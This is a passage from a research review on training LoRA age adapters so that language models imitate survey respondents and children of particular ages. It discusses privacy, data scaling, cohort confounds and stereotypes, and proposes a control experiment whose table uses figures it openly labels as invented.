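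Federated learning, surveyed by Mao and colleagues, can reduce some of this risk. Each school or hospital trains an adapter on its own computers and shares only the changes to the weights. LoRA suits this because those changes are small. For data with strict sharing rules, such as the European retirement survey, one institution could do all the work on its own machines. Neither approach replaces consent, and a shared adapter might still reveal something about the people whose data trained it.

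**Small and local collections.** The speech and writing behind Shen and colleagues' skill cards could also be used to train adapters. But the material from younger children is mostly speech, so an adapter might learn the differences between speech and essays as if they were effects of age.

Improvement slows as training data grows. Suh and colleagues found that a quarter of the poll data gave 72% to 78% of the total improvement. They estimate that one model would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. Their training polls came from 53 rounds of a survey that runs about 20 rounds a year. At that rate, collecting the rest would take more than 60 years, unless researchers added groups or other surveys.

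**Cohorts that change.** In any single survey,

year of birth = year of survey − age

so the oldest people are also those born earliest. An adapter trained on people who were 75 in 2011 learns from a generation born in 1936. Someone who is 75 in 2026 was born in 1951 and may have spent decades working at a computer. The adapter can't tell which of the first group's habits came from being 75 and which from growing up in the 1940s. Suh and colleagues leave changes of opinion over time as an open question. The European retirement survey offers a partial answer, because it has followed some of the same people since 2004. A model trained on answers from one year could be tested on the same people, and on a new set of 75-year-olds, some years later. For children the problem is more urgent, because slang, games and favourite videos can change within a school year.

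**Learned stereotypes.** An adapter learns how to portray age from its training text, including any stereotypes introduced by the person or model that wrote it. If a model turns survey answers into conversation, the adapter also learns that model's writing patterns. A model used to write pupils' errors will favour the kinds it generates most easily. Text that adults write on behalf of children has the same problem. Training that rewards contrast can mislead a model even when the data are good. Kolluri and colleagues' second method trained the model to prefer one person's answer to a different person's, which might lead it to exaggerate the differences between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old. They don't report whether it did.

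### The missing experiment

To test an age adapter, researchers need a fairly simple comparison. They can give one base model the same age prompt with and without the adapter, and compare both sets of answers with those of real people of that age who were not in the training data. Williams and colleagues came close to this with their Reddit adapters, but compared each adapter only with its own group.

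The European retirement survey could supply the people. Its 2021–2022 round covers 69,448 of them in 28 countries. Garzón and colleagues, who used it to test personas without any training, suggest that fine-tuning may be needed to deal with the errors that remained, such as too many right answers to financial questions. Researchers could train one adapter on people aged 75 to 84 and another on the same number aged 50 to 59. Both would then answer new questions as people of both ages. The results might look like this, with invented distances from real answers:

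| | Against new people aged 50–59 | Against new people aged 75–84 |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Adapter trained on ages 50–59 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Adapter trained on ages 75–84 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

An adapter trained on the right age reduces the error by 0.09, but one trained on the wrong age still reduces it by 0.07, so only 0.02 of the reduction comes from matching the age. Reporting only the first and last figures in the right-hand column would make the whole 0.09 look like an effect of matching the age.

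Besides the distance, the study would need to measure the age-gap ratio and the spread of answers within each group, because an adapter could improve the distance while leaving the difference between the two ages wrong.

A recent study without fine-tuning shows how much a weaker test can miss. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to rate how pleasant 900 photographs were, as a young, a middle-aged and an older adult, and compared the results with ratings by 822 people. Without a stated age, the models closely matched the average human rating, with a typical correlation of 0.89. When given an age, 16 of the 17 gave lower ratings as an older adult than as a young one.

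But these changes were almost unrelated to how people of different ages see particular pictures. After adjustment for how pleasant each picture was overall, the correlations between the models' age differences and people's ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, while a perfect model could have reached about 0.60. On 54 pleasant but sensitive pictures, the older personas' ratings were 0.85 points lower than the young personas' on a seven-point scale, whereas older people's ratings were 0.44 points higher than younger people's.

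The adjustment is worth copying because, without it, a rule based only on how pleasant a picture was would have reached a correlation of 0.90 with the human age differences. Tests of age adapters should likewise require them to outperform the best rule that doesn't use age.

Ridoy and colleagues also tried giving the model real people's ratings of other pictures, but the correlation on 600 new pictures was only 0.105. The study's main weakness is that just 41 of the raters were 60 or older, although a check with planted effects suggests that the study would usually have detected a true correlation of 0.20.

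For children, Balog and Bakken's Norwegian reading data would allow a first version. Researchers could train an adapter on the answers of half of the fifth-graders to half of the questions, then test it on the remaining pupils and questions, with an adapter trained on fourth-graders for comparison. They could check whether it misses the same questions as the pupils and chooses the same wrong answers. The pupils took the test anonymously, so using their answers would raise fewer privacy problems than using recordings of their voices. The test would show whether the adapter reads like a 10-year-old, but researchers would have to run it in the town again to see whether it still orders coffee.
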